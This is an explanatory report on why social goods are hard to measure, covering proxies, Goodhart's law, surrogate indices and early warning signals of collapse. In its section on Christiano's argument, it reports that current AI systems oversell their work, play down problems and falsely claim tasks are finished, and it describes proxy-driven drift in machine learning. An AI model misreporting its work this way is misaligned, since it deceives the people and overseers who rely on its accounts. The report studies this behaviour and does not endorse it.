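# What makes a social good hard to measure: delay, diffuseness, counterfactuality and contestedness

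## What it takes to measure a social good

A social good is something valuable that a society has or lacks, such as trust between strangers, fair courts or an educated public. Some social goods are easy to measure. A health ministry can count vaccinations, for example. Others matter at least as much but are far harder to measure. Nobody can reliably measure whether a country's institutions are healthy, or whether its citizens understand the world better than their parents did. Results may come decades late, or be spread so thinly that they can't be distinguished from ordinary fluctuations. Sometimes the whole value lies in a disaster that never happened, and sometimes people disagree about what the good is. It helps to know which of these problems applies, because waiting longer solves only some of them.

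### From an idea to a number

Social scientists commonly divide measurement into four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, 2024).

To measure trust, a researcher starts with the background concept, which is everything people mean by the word, such as lending a neighbour a ladder, believing that judges are honest, or drinking the tap water. The researcher then picks one of these meanings and writes it down, perhaps as "the expectation that a stranger will not cheat you when he could". This definition is called the systematized concept. The third step is to choose an instrument, also called an indicator, such as a survey question about whether most people are trustworthy, or an experiment in which researchers drop wallets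 in the street and count how many come back. The instrument produces the scores, which are one person's answer on one afternoon and, after averaging, a percentage for the country.

The definition can leave out something people cared about. For example, a country might score well on trust in strangers while hardly anyone there trusts the courts. A critic who complains that the score "misses trust" may mean that the definition is too narrow, or that the survey question fails to capture the definition. Better survey questions would fix only the second problem. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to confuse the two because they often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, with little or no definition in between.

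An indicator can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993) gave the example of a very good inner-city high school that sends few students to Princeton but many into jobs at Lockheed or the Bank of America. The number who get such jobs may be unknown because no routine report covers it. Wilson added that a hospital's recovery rate for a disease may depend more on the patients' habits than on anything the hospital does.

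The scores also contain errors. Some are random, as when a respondent misreads the question or is in a bad mood. These tend to cancel, and with n independent answers the typical random error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many respondents halve it. A larger sample does not reduce bias. If people overstate their trust because it sounds generous, a survey of ten million people will overstate it as much as a survey of one thousand, even though its margin of error is smaller.

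Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users want it to capture. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing that matters, such as a test score used in place of understanding. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* states that all social indicators are, strictly speaking, proxies, because they stand in for phenomena that nobody can measure directly. It also describes a recurring pattern in which campaigns for new indicators begin with extreme optimism and their practitioners later become too pessimistic.

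The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that people check some judgments by relying on many others, and they can check a proxy for a good that nobody can observe directly in the same way. His example was the Müller-Lyer figure, a drawing in which the shorter of two lines looks longer. A viewer can correct the error with a ruler, but only by assuming that the ruler is rigid and that the lines keep their length while it moves. People who use numbers about social programs also have to take some things for granted. Campbell therefore wanted evaluators to treat the numbers as suspect when they contradicted what staff, clients and neighbours reported, until the evaluators understood why. Either the numbers or the reports may be wrong. Campbell pointed out that even in a physics laboratory, people usually discover that a meter is broken because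 somebody has a sense of what it ought to show.

### When people act on the number

A proxy that measures a social good well may stop doing so once people are rewarded for improving it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, when he argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more loosely, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This happens because the reward applies to every way of improving the number, including ways that do not improve the good itself. Hospital waiting times, for example, ordinarily fall because doctors see patients sooner, so short waits are a fair sign of prompt care. Once a minister rewards short waits, a manager can also shorten the recorded wait by starting the clock later, even if doctors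 see patients no sooner.

Campbell's law is closely related to Goodhart's law, but it also covers damage to the process being measured. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it monitors. *Campbell's Law* repeats Campbell's own example of a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have solved the case, which makes the statistic inaccurate. They also press suspects to confess, as part of a plea bargain, to crimes the suspects did not commit. These false confessions do more harm, because each one closes a case whose real culprit is still free. School test scores are the most familiar example of both laws, and computer scientists have since built formal models of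 what happens to unmeasured goods when someone optimizes heavily for a proxy.

### Christiano's argument about machine learning

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended this worry to AI. He began with a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, or can build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever will win his vote. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. They don't suit helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to check whether the help succeeded. The helper therefore needs to understand why a piece of advice leads to a good outcome.

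Christiano offered five pairs of goals in which the first is easy to measure and the second is hard. They include persuading someone versus helping them find out what is true, reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction with life versus helping them live well. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue. Christiano argued that machine learning widens the gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies and possible actions, but needs a score to guide the search.

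Institutions will notice when a proxy fails and fix it, and Christiano expected this to work "for a while". As the system grows more complex, fixing proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and comes to depend on trial and error, judged by something measurable. For example, a police force that at first reduces complaints by policing better ends up suppressing them. Drift is a convenient name for this growing gap between what a system optimizes and what people care about.

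*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that measurable goals are easier for everyone, human institutions included, so Christiano's argument depends on the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals being much larger for machine learning than for people. The critic doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that any of the objections is decisive. In the discussion under his post, Christiano wrote that in the median case people do solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that the essay describes what failure would look like if they did not. Carl Shulman answered that intermediate scenarios looked unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the kind of manipulation that click-maximizing social media produce, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all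 control over the future.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. They do this mostly on tasks that a program cannot easily check, as Christiano's argument predicts. But the same behaviour turns up on larger and more difficult tasks, so difficulty might explain part of it.

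*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives a reason to be cautious about calling a task impossible to verify. It tested twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a published experiment, with three attempts each, and marked every attempt against fourteen requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged simply as right or wrong, but the models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the task would have looked impossible to verify because the attempts were too poor for a checker to tell apart, an obstacle that went away as the attempts improved.

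A goal that looks unmeasurable may become measurable with better tools or more time, in which case the drift that Christiano feared is partly temporary. If results take ten years, somebody can keep records and train a system on them ten years from now. But more records won't provide a way to score the results if people disagree about what would count as success.

### Five difficulties and the test for a built-in one

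It helps to define each difficulty by its cure.

| Difficulty | What it is | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Results appear long after the decisions that cause them | Waiting |
| Diffuseness | An effect spreads so thinly over people or places that ordinary variation drowns it | A larger sample |
| Counterfactuality | The good consists in a difference from what would otherwise have happened | Sight of the other world |
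| Contestedness | People disagree, on grounds of value, about what the good is | Agreement on meaning |
| Reactivity | Measuring, rewarding or serving people changes the thing under measurement | A measure that the people under measurement cannot affect |

A single project can have all five problems. Suppose a city pays for reading lessons for four-year-olds. The benefits it hopes for come in adult life, and may amount to a slightly better chance of steady work for each child, which can't be seen in any one of them. Many of the children would have learned to read well anyway. Their parents disagree about whether a well-educated adult is one who fits in or one who argues back. And if the city pays teachers according to scores on a reading test, they will teach to the test.

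How hard a good is to measure also depends on who is judging it. Even after an operation, a patient often cannot tell whether it was necessary, though the surgeon may know. Economists use the term "credence good" for anything whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

A difficulty in measuring a social good is permanent if it would defeat even an observer with complete records of the actual world, covering every conversation, payment and illness, past and future. Other difficulties are practical, and more time, data, money or skill would remove them.

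Delay is a practical obstacle by this test, because the observer can look at later records. A practical obstacle may still be expensive to overcome, and the results may come too late for a minister who has to decide now. Diffuseness is also a practical obstacle, as long as the question is whether something changed, because an observer with everyone's records could see a change of one part in a thousand.

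Counterfactuality is a different problem, because the records show how the four-year-olds fared with the lessons but not how the same children would have fared without them. Campbell described a case close to the thought experiment. To evaluate a school reform in a city of 100,000 people, an American agency planned to have five anthropologists study the school system for five years. They arrived after the reform had begun, and the plan didn't include studying a comparable city without one. Campbell doubted that, without a comparison, they could tell which of the things they saw were due to the reform, however closely they watched. Evaluators learn a great deal from comparisons, which they build best by assigning people to a program at random. But they still have to infer how participants would have fared without the program from how other people fared, and the inference is only as good as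 the resemblance between the groups.

Complete records also fail to resolve contestedness, at least where the dispute is about values. An observer who knows what every citizen means by "fair" still cannot say whose meaning should count. Complete records remove only some of the distortions caused by reactivity. The observer does not need to ask anyone anything, so the distortions that come from asking disappear. But if the test has already changed how the teachers teach, the records contain only the changed classrooms, and what the lessons would have been like otherwise is another counterfactual question.

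### Earlier ways of sorting the hard cases

In the 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, Wilson sorted government agencies into four kinds, based on whether anyone can observe the work their employees do (outputs) and whether anyone can observe its effects (outcomes). Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied the scheme to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development and found all four kinds of work there.

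| Wilson's type | Outputs observable | Outcomes observable | Example from the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping clients into employment |
| Coping | No | No | Social work to protect children |

Tavich drew the boundaries between the boxes as dashed lines because tasks can fall into more than one box. Paying pensioners is production work, but catching fraud among the claims requires discretion that is harder to observe. Wilson had advised using the scheme "with caution". Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, argues that Wilson handled such categories more carefully than many of his successors.

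For this report, a larger gap in the scheme is that it identifies outcomes that are hard to observe but not the reasons they are hard to observe. Wilson's own later essay on the police shows why those reasons matter. Anyone can look up a city's murder rate, but one cannot assume that the police deserve the blame when it rises or the credit when it falls, because their contribution to it is hard to see. Police forces therefore fall back on response times and arrest rates, which may have no relation to public order.

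Wilson proposed measuring one neighbourhood at a time, by hiring a resident to count panhandlers and suspected drug dealers at set hours, telephoning a random sample of households, and repeating both after the police had acted. This deals well with diffuseness, since an effect that is lost in city-wide figures may be obvious on one street. Contestedness was not much of a problem here, because research by Wesley Skogan had found broad agreement across social groups about what a safe and orderly neighbourhood is. The method does not solve the problem of counterfactuality, because a before-and-after comparison measures the effect of the police only if the street would otherwise have stayed the same and the trouble has not just moved nearby. Wilson thought that such displacement was usually well short of complete.

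In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Much the same asymmetry troubled Christiano, but Wei presented it as good news. He named five properties that make a task easy to verify, and they only partly overlap with the difficulties above.

"Objective truth", by which Wei means that everyone agrees what a good solution is, amounts to the absence of contestedness. Speed, which Wei sets at a few seconds per check, is the absence of delay. Low noise means that the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible, which diffuseness and proxies of poor validity prevent. Scalability means that one can check many solutions at once. A computer can do this for ways of fitting eleven small hexagons into a larger one, which is Wei's example of a problem with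 all five properties. Counterfactuality is the difficulty closest to a lack of scalability, since a country cannot run two constitutions side by side on the same people. The last property, a continuous reward that lets one rank solutions from better to worse, has no counterpart among the five difficulties. Wei's list does not cover reactivity, which is understandable because checking a puzzle such as Sudoku does not change it.

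Wei also observed that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases does for a program. These difficulties are practical and can be reduced with effort. Wei gives a new diet of only bison and broccoli as a hard case to verify, since it takes a moment to propose but years to test on a general population. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the evidence for the law includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

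Others have used simpler classifications. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or if success is hard to check even when the goal is clear, which is close to the distinction between a bad definition and a bad indicator. *LLM verification* (2025) separates properties whose truth depends on human judgment, which it says take few resources to verify, from properties whose truth depends on the world, which it says take many. That distinction works for whether an essay reads well, but less well for whether a court is fair. Human judgment is certainly part of the truth about a court's fairness, but people disagree about it, and even those who agree would have to know how the court treats people they will never meet.

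## Delay: results that arrive too late to guide a decision

A school authority setting class sizes this spring may care most about what the children will earn at thirty, but for years it will have only test scores. Waiting solves this problem of delay because the earnings figures eventually arrive, but it can never show how the same children would have fared in larger classes.

The authority still has to choose this spring. It can wait to see later earnings, by which time a generation of children will have gone through school, or it can guess at them from early results.

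### Why a late result is harder to trace to its cause

Other teachers, illnesses, recessions and marriages all affect a person's earnings between a reading lesson at age four and a pay slip at thirty. Suppose luck changes a person's income by a random amount each year, and that these changes are permanent, independent and equally variable. After 25 years, the variance due to luck is 25 times what it was after one year, so a study needs 25 times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

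A lottery for places in the program helps a great deal, because chance events later on then affect both groups alike. It can't prevent every later problem, though. Some people drop out of contact, and if the successful ones are easier to trace, the groups no longer match. Families who lost the lottery may also find a similar program elsewhere. Without a lottery, a researcher looking back over 25 years also has to rule out every other difference between the families who enrolled and those who didn't, often using records kept for other purposes. An early check can mislead too, since some harms stay invisible until they reach a tipping point.

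### Predicting the late result from early ones

A surrogate is an early outcome that researchers use to predict a later one. Cancer trials, for example, use tumour growth in place of deaths. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a good surrogate: treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value should have the same late outcomes.

A single surrogate rarely meets this condition. Smaller classes may raise earnings partly by teaching children to get on with others, which a mathematics test does not measure. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs past records of people's early and late outcomes, which need not show who received any treatment. It also needs records from a new experiment that show who received the treatment and each participant's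 early outcomes, though the late outcomes have not happened yet.

The researcher starts with the past records and estimates the average late outcome Y among people with early outcomes s and background characteristics x. This estimate is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The next step is to compute μ for everyone in the new experiment from their own early outcomes and background. If a lottery decided who got the treatment, the estimated long-run effect τ is the difference between the two groups' averages:

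τ = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated]

When the relation is linear, calculating the index takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose a program raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing high school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted gain in the chance of finishing high school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

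The prediction is right if two assumptions hold, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of early outcomes. It requires the treatment to affect the late outcome only through those early outcomes, and it also fails if something unmeasured affects both the early and late outcomes. Comparability means that people in the new experiment do as well later as people with the same early outcomes and background did in the past. Researchers cannot test either assumption with the two sets of records, because the records include nobody whose treatment and late outcome are both known.

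Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work, for which nine years of results already existed. They treated the Riverside trial as the new experiment, set aside its later results, and built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places. The program raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Using data from only the first year and a half, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Averaging the program's effect over that same period gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect later faded.

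This is a good result, but the test was easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the first year and a half, so the index had to predict only the remaining five sixths. With one quarter of data it gave 1.1 points, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the full nine years to compare with. The comparability assumption also failed their own check, by about one percentage point. When they dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so nearly all the precision came from that assumption. They propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in the past, so that the next job program could use one of them.

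### A predicted gain that is really a loss

Suppose the city that pays for reading lessons for four-year-olds wants to know how they affect earnings at age thirty. In its old records, each extra point on a reading test at age seven is associated with $200 more in annual earnings at thirty. The lessons raise scores by 5 points, so the index predicts a gain of $1,000 a year.

Now suppose that only $40 of the $200 comes from reading better. The other $160 arises because children with high scores tend to come from calmer homes, which the lessons don't change. Suppose also that the lessons replace an hour of play in which the children learned to get along with each other, and that losing it costs each of them $500 a year at age thirty.

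| Route to earnings at thirty | What the index predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Higher reading score | 5 × $200 = +$1,000 | 5 × $40 = +$200 |
| Less play | Nothing | −$500 |
| Total | +$1,000 | −$300 |

A larger experiment would only make the city more confident of the wrong answer, but better records would help. If the city had data on the children's homes, it could compare children from similar homes and find the $40. If it had also measured how well seven-year-olds get along, part of the $500 would have shown up early. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason. Their example is an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. Clicks predict sales well as long as the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error.

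Statisticians call a case like the city's a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) list three ways this can arise in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. The lessons illustrate two of them, a harm that bypasses the surrogate and a hidden cause of both the surrogate and the outcome, such as a calm home. The third is that the treatment improves the surrogate in some people and the true outcome in different people.

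### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The most famous case comes from cardiology. Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave each patient a drug and used a heart monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only the 1,727 patients in whom it did, three quarters of those recruited, were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure, fewer extra beats, in every patient who entered the comparison.

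After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Counting the extra beats more accurately would not have helped, because the drugs did suppress them. The investigators did not know how the drugs killed people, so nobody can say with confidence which route led to the paradox. Counting deaths for only ten months was enough to overturn a belief that had seemed obvious to doctors.

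Results on the true outcome, like those on a surrogate, can be misapplied to patients who are not comparable to those studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the trial's warning to patients with other heart diseases, whom the trial had never enrolled.

### The housing vouchers that seemed to do nothing

A surrogate can also hide a benefit. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a lottery between 1994 and 1998 among about 4,600 families in public housing in poor parts of five large cities. Some families received a voucher they could use only in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%, others received an ordinary housing voucher, and a control group received none.

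The early results on schooling and pay were disappointing. In *Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2006), Sanbonmatsu, Kling and colleagues tested more than 5,000 of the children four to seven years after the lottery and found no significant effect on reading or mathematics scores in any age group. The vouchers greatly improved the adults' mental and physical health but did not raise their earnings or those of older teenagers. Some people concluded that neighbourhoods matter little for economic success.

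In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) returned to the experiment once the youngest children were old enough to work, and linked the families to their tax returns. Children who were under 13 when their families used the restricted voucher to move had incomes about $3,500 a year, or 31%, higher in their mid-twenties. Those who moved between 13 and 18 gained nothing or lost slightly. The benefit declined steadily with age at the move, which suggests that each year of childhood in a better neighbourhood matters.

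An index that relied on test scores would have predicted roughly no effect on the young children's earnings. The gain appeared only in the late data, and the lottery made it credible. Without a lottery, a sceptic could say that the parents who managed to move were more determined than those who stayed. Even this study relied on prediction, because the children had only just started work. Its estimate that moving at about age eight raises lifetime earnings by $302,000, or $99,000 in present value, uses their early incomes as a surrogate for the rest of their careers.

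Such underestimates seem to be common, at least in development economics. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied several versions of the surrogate index to nine long-run trials in that field and found that the estimates were too low on average. A likely reason is that the early measures miss some benefits, as test scores missed the vouchers' benefits.

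Other errors push estimates up. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes like the calm homes lead to overestimates. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another source of overestimates. If people who did well early also received further help later, anyone relying on the old records will credit the early success with the results of that help. A new program that offers no later help will then look better than it is. Because the errors run in both directions, a city cannot correct its estimates by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

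### How online platforms estimate the long run

Companies that run online platforms have a lot of practice at predicting long-term effects from short-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting a few days to three months. A typical problem is to use a week of clicks and comments to predict how a change in the ranking of posts will affect the number of daily users six months later.

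The experts mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a case where a more elaborate index was worth using. After the first month, the index gave estimates of a treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to treat directly from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

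The exceptions matter more for social goods, because they often involve quality. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more. The company also weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. A month later these users were more active by most measures, but two years later they were less active. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but after three months it had more than made up the loss. In all three cases, a company that relied on the early numbers would have chosen the lower-quality option.

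The platforms were predicting how much people would use a service after two months, which is a short delay and an outcome that is easy to count. The 95% at Netflix therefore provides little reassurance about goods like an educated public. The experts also warned that the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome, may predict poorly for new products and for radical changes to existing ones. They described how a surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome once staff try to raise it. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days. This raises activity on day 7 but removes the original reason for expecting activity on day 60.

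Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared seven methods in simulations and on real experiments, and found that a violation of surrogacy can be large enough to ruin an estimate but too small for a statistical test to detect. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 7.2% of the time instead of 95%. The test detected the violation in only 11% of random splits of the data.

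In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the test did detect the problem. But a large sample also narrows the interval around the wrong estimate, so even a small violation can make the interval miss the true value. When Chen's simulations went from 10,000 people to 100,000, the harmful violations that the test missed were smaller, but it still missed some.

Chen recommends a method that corrects the prediction with whatever late outcomes have already arrived. If people join an experiment over several weeks, the earliest participants' outcomes arrive first. The analyst compares the predicted effect with the actual effect in that group and uses the difference to adjust the estimate for everyone else. This is much safer than trusting the surrogates alone, but the analyst still has to wait for some outcomes, and the early joiners have to resemble the later ones.

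### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI could improve the surrogate index by estimating μ more accurately from the same records, or by supplying more early outcomes, for example by coding teachers' notes or lesson recordings that nobody has time to code by hand. Additional outcomes are likely to help more, because they cover more of the routes by which a treatment works, which makes surrogacy more plausible. A more accurate μ does not correct for a false assumption, and Chen found the same failures with a simple linear model and a more flexible machine-learning one. In the city's case, a perfect predictor of earnings from reading scores would still give $200 a point, because that is the true relation in the old records.

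Statistical methods can also remove some of the confounding. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses indirect measures of hidden causes, such as test scores from before a job training program as a sign of ability. On data from Job Corps, an American training program, the method came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. But it still requires the assumption that no effect bypasses the early outcomes. If the treatment and the late outcome never appear in the same records, the data can't reveal the size of such an effect.

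Interventions without precedent, such as AI, are harder still. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor and their essays improve. In the old records, pupils who handed in good essays became adults who could write, largely because they had written the essays themselves. If the tutor now does part of the writing, the same grade indicates less skill, and even a model that fits the old records perfectly will predict a benefit that may not exist. Comparability also requires that every combination of early outcomes and background in the new experiment could have occurred in the old data. A pupil who writes brilliantly with the tutor but cannot write a paragraph without it may have no counterpart in that data.

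Arguably, nothing is wholly without precedent. An AI tutor resembles a human tutor in some respects and a calculator in others, and both have long histories. A capable AI might also reason from causes, as engineers do when they use their understanding of steel to predict how a new kind of bridge will behave. This is probably the best hope for predicting the effects of something new, but it works for bridges because engineers have tested the theory many times on finished structures. Cardiologists also had a plausible account of why suppressing extra heartbeats should save lives, and only the count of deaths showed that it was wrong. An AI with a better theory of how children learn would still need late outcomes, from something reasonably similar, to show that the theory was better.

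Those outcomes may also come too late because the product has changed. Sigerson and colleagues list as an open problem that engineers keep changing the product during many long experiments, so the final result belongs to a whole sequence of versions. AI systems change especially fast. A child who starts with an AI tutor at seven in 2026 will turn thirty in 2049, and the earnings figures will then measure the effects of a tutor that schools replaced decades earlier. Ministers in 2049 will be deciding about a different tutor, but they will still be better placed if some schools get the current one by lottery now and somebody keeps the records. The officials who ran the voucher lottery in the 1990s could not have known that its most important result would be what the youngest children earned twenty years later.

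## Decline that stays hidden until collapse

A surrogate can help a decision-maker only if something measurable changes early, and some goods show almost no measurable change until they collapse. Depositors may leave their money in a bank for years, through good news and bad, and then withdraw it all in two days. Anyone tracking the bank's deposits before the run would have seen a steady line, even as depositors became less willing to keep their money there after a scare.

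Ecologists call a system's ability to recover from shocks its resilience. They have worked out how to estimate it from ordinary fluctuations, so in principle they can detect a loss of resilience while the system still looks healthy. The mathematics is sound, and the method has worked in experiments on whole lakes. However, it does much worse on historical records, and most societies lack the data it needs.

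### How a small step can cause a collapse

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system abruptly into a different state. The shift usually requires a feedback loop, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to withdraw.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, use a model of a harvested population, such as a stock of fish. The population X grows towards a limit of 10 and loses fish to a harvest of strength c:

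dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

Solving the equation for a few values of c gives the following steady states, for a stock that starts out healthy.

| Harvest strength c | Population | Catch per unit of time | Time for half of a small shock to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 2.61 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The tipping point lies between the last two rows. Cutting the harvest to 2.6 again would not bring the fish back, because the small population is also stable at that level. The harvest would have to fall below about 1.8 for the fish to recover.

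In this model the largest catch that can last is at c = 2.6, right beside the tipping point, so a manager who raised the harvest for as long as the catch kept growing would end up close to collapse. The population falls from 8.9 to 5.0 on the way there, but that decline doesn't show that the next small increase in harvest could cause a collapse. The last column does show a warning sign called critical slowing down, in which the population recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears the threshold.

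### Why fluctuations grow

Nobody can push a whole society and time its recovery, but small shocks hit it constantly. In the simplest model, a good deviates from its usual level by y, and each period keeps a share f of the last deviation and adds a random shock e:

y(next) = f × y(now) + e

If the shocks are independent and have variance s², the variance V of the deviations settles where V = f²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − f²).

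| Share kept, f | Periods for half of a shock to fade | Variance, as a multiple of the shock variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The average deviation is zero in every row, so the decline does not show in the average level. The variance grows because old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive. The correlation between one period and the next, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals f, so it rises too. Analysts usually calculate both in a window that moves along the record and treat an upward trend as a warning. Autocorrelation is a useful check on variance because larger shocks raise the variance even when resilience has not changed.

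### Warnings in lakes and in the climate record

Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Experiments are the best tests of such warning signals. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored the lake next door for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

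A later experiment tested whether a warning can come early enough to help. Researchers gradually fertilized a lake to cause an algal bloom and stopped when the statistics crossed limits they had set in advance. According to the University of Virginia, whose scientist Michael Pace led the study, the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, and the algae soon declined after the fertilizing stopped. To tell whether the alarm was false, the team needed a second lake that it kept fertilizing, and that lake had a large bloom.

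In *Time scale of resilience loss*, the instruments took a reading every five minutes for 119 days, or about 34,000 readings per lake. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter, a leader of the earlier experiment, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the method requires intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

### Why past collapses are misleading evidence

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find warnings too easily. The prosecutor's fallacy is a mistake about evidence in court. A random innocent person may be very unlikely to match a witness's description, but in a city of millions several innocent people will, so a match does not make guilt likely.

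Researchers simulated populations under constant conditions, so resilience never declined, but over a long enough run some populations died out by chance. In the period just before 266 of these collapses, variance and autocorrelation, which are used as warning signs of declining resilience, tended to rise more than in the other runs. A population that dies out by chance has to suffer several bad periods in a row, which looks like slow recovery.

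This objection applies to the eight climate changes, which researchers chose because they had happened, but not to the lake experiments, where the ecologists picked the lakes beforehand. Studies of historical data can address it by including many cases in which nothing collapsed.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested early warning signals on plankton records from nine lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They used 44 series from systems approaching a tipping point and 242 from systems that were not, each covering 9 to 30 years. The best group of methods, which combined several kinds of plankton, classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the margins of error for both figures included 50%. The traditional moving window on a single yearly series classified 29% correctly, which is worse than tossing a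 coin. The researchers judged that only four of the eighteen plankton communities had gone through a real tipping point. Several others had changed abruptly in other ways, and theory predicts no slowing down in many such cases.

### Collapses that give no warning

Slowing down occurs when conditions change gradually and the system stays close to its resting state. A large enough shock can tip a system whose resilience has not declined. A system can also tip without losing its local stability if conditions change faster than it can follow. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a study of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, describes the standard indicators as ineffective in both situations.

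Even a system that approaches collapse gradually can give no warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse. The slowing down affects a particular combination of variables, so someone measuring a different one may miss it. Choosing the right combination requires detailed knowledge of the approaching collapse, which people often get only afterwards.

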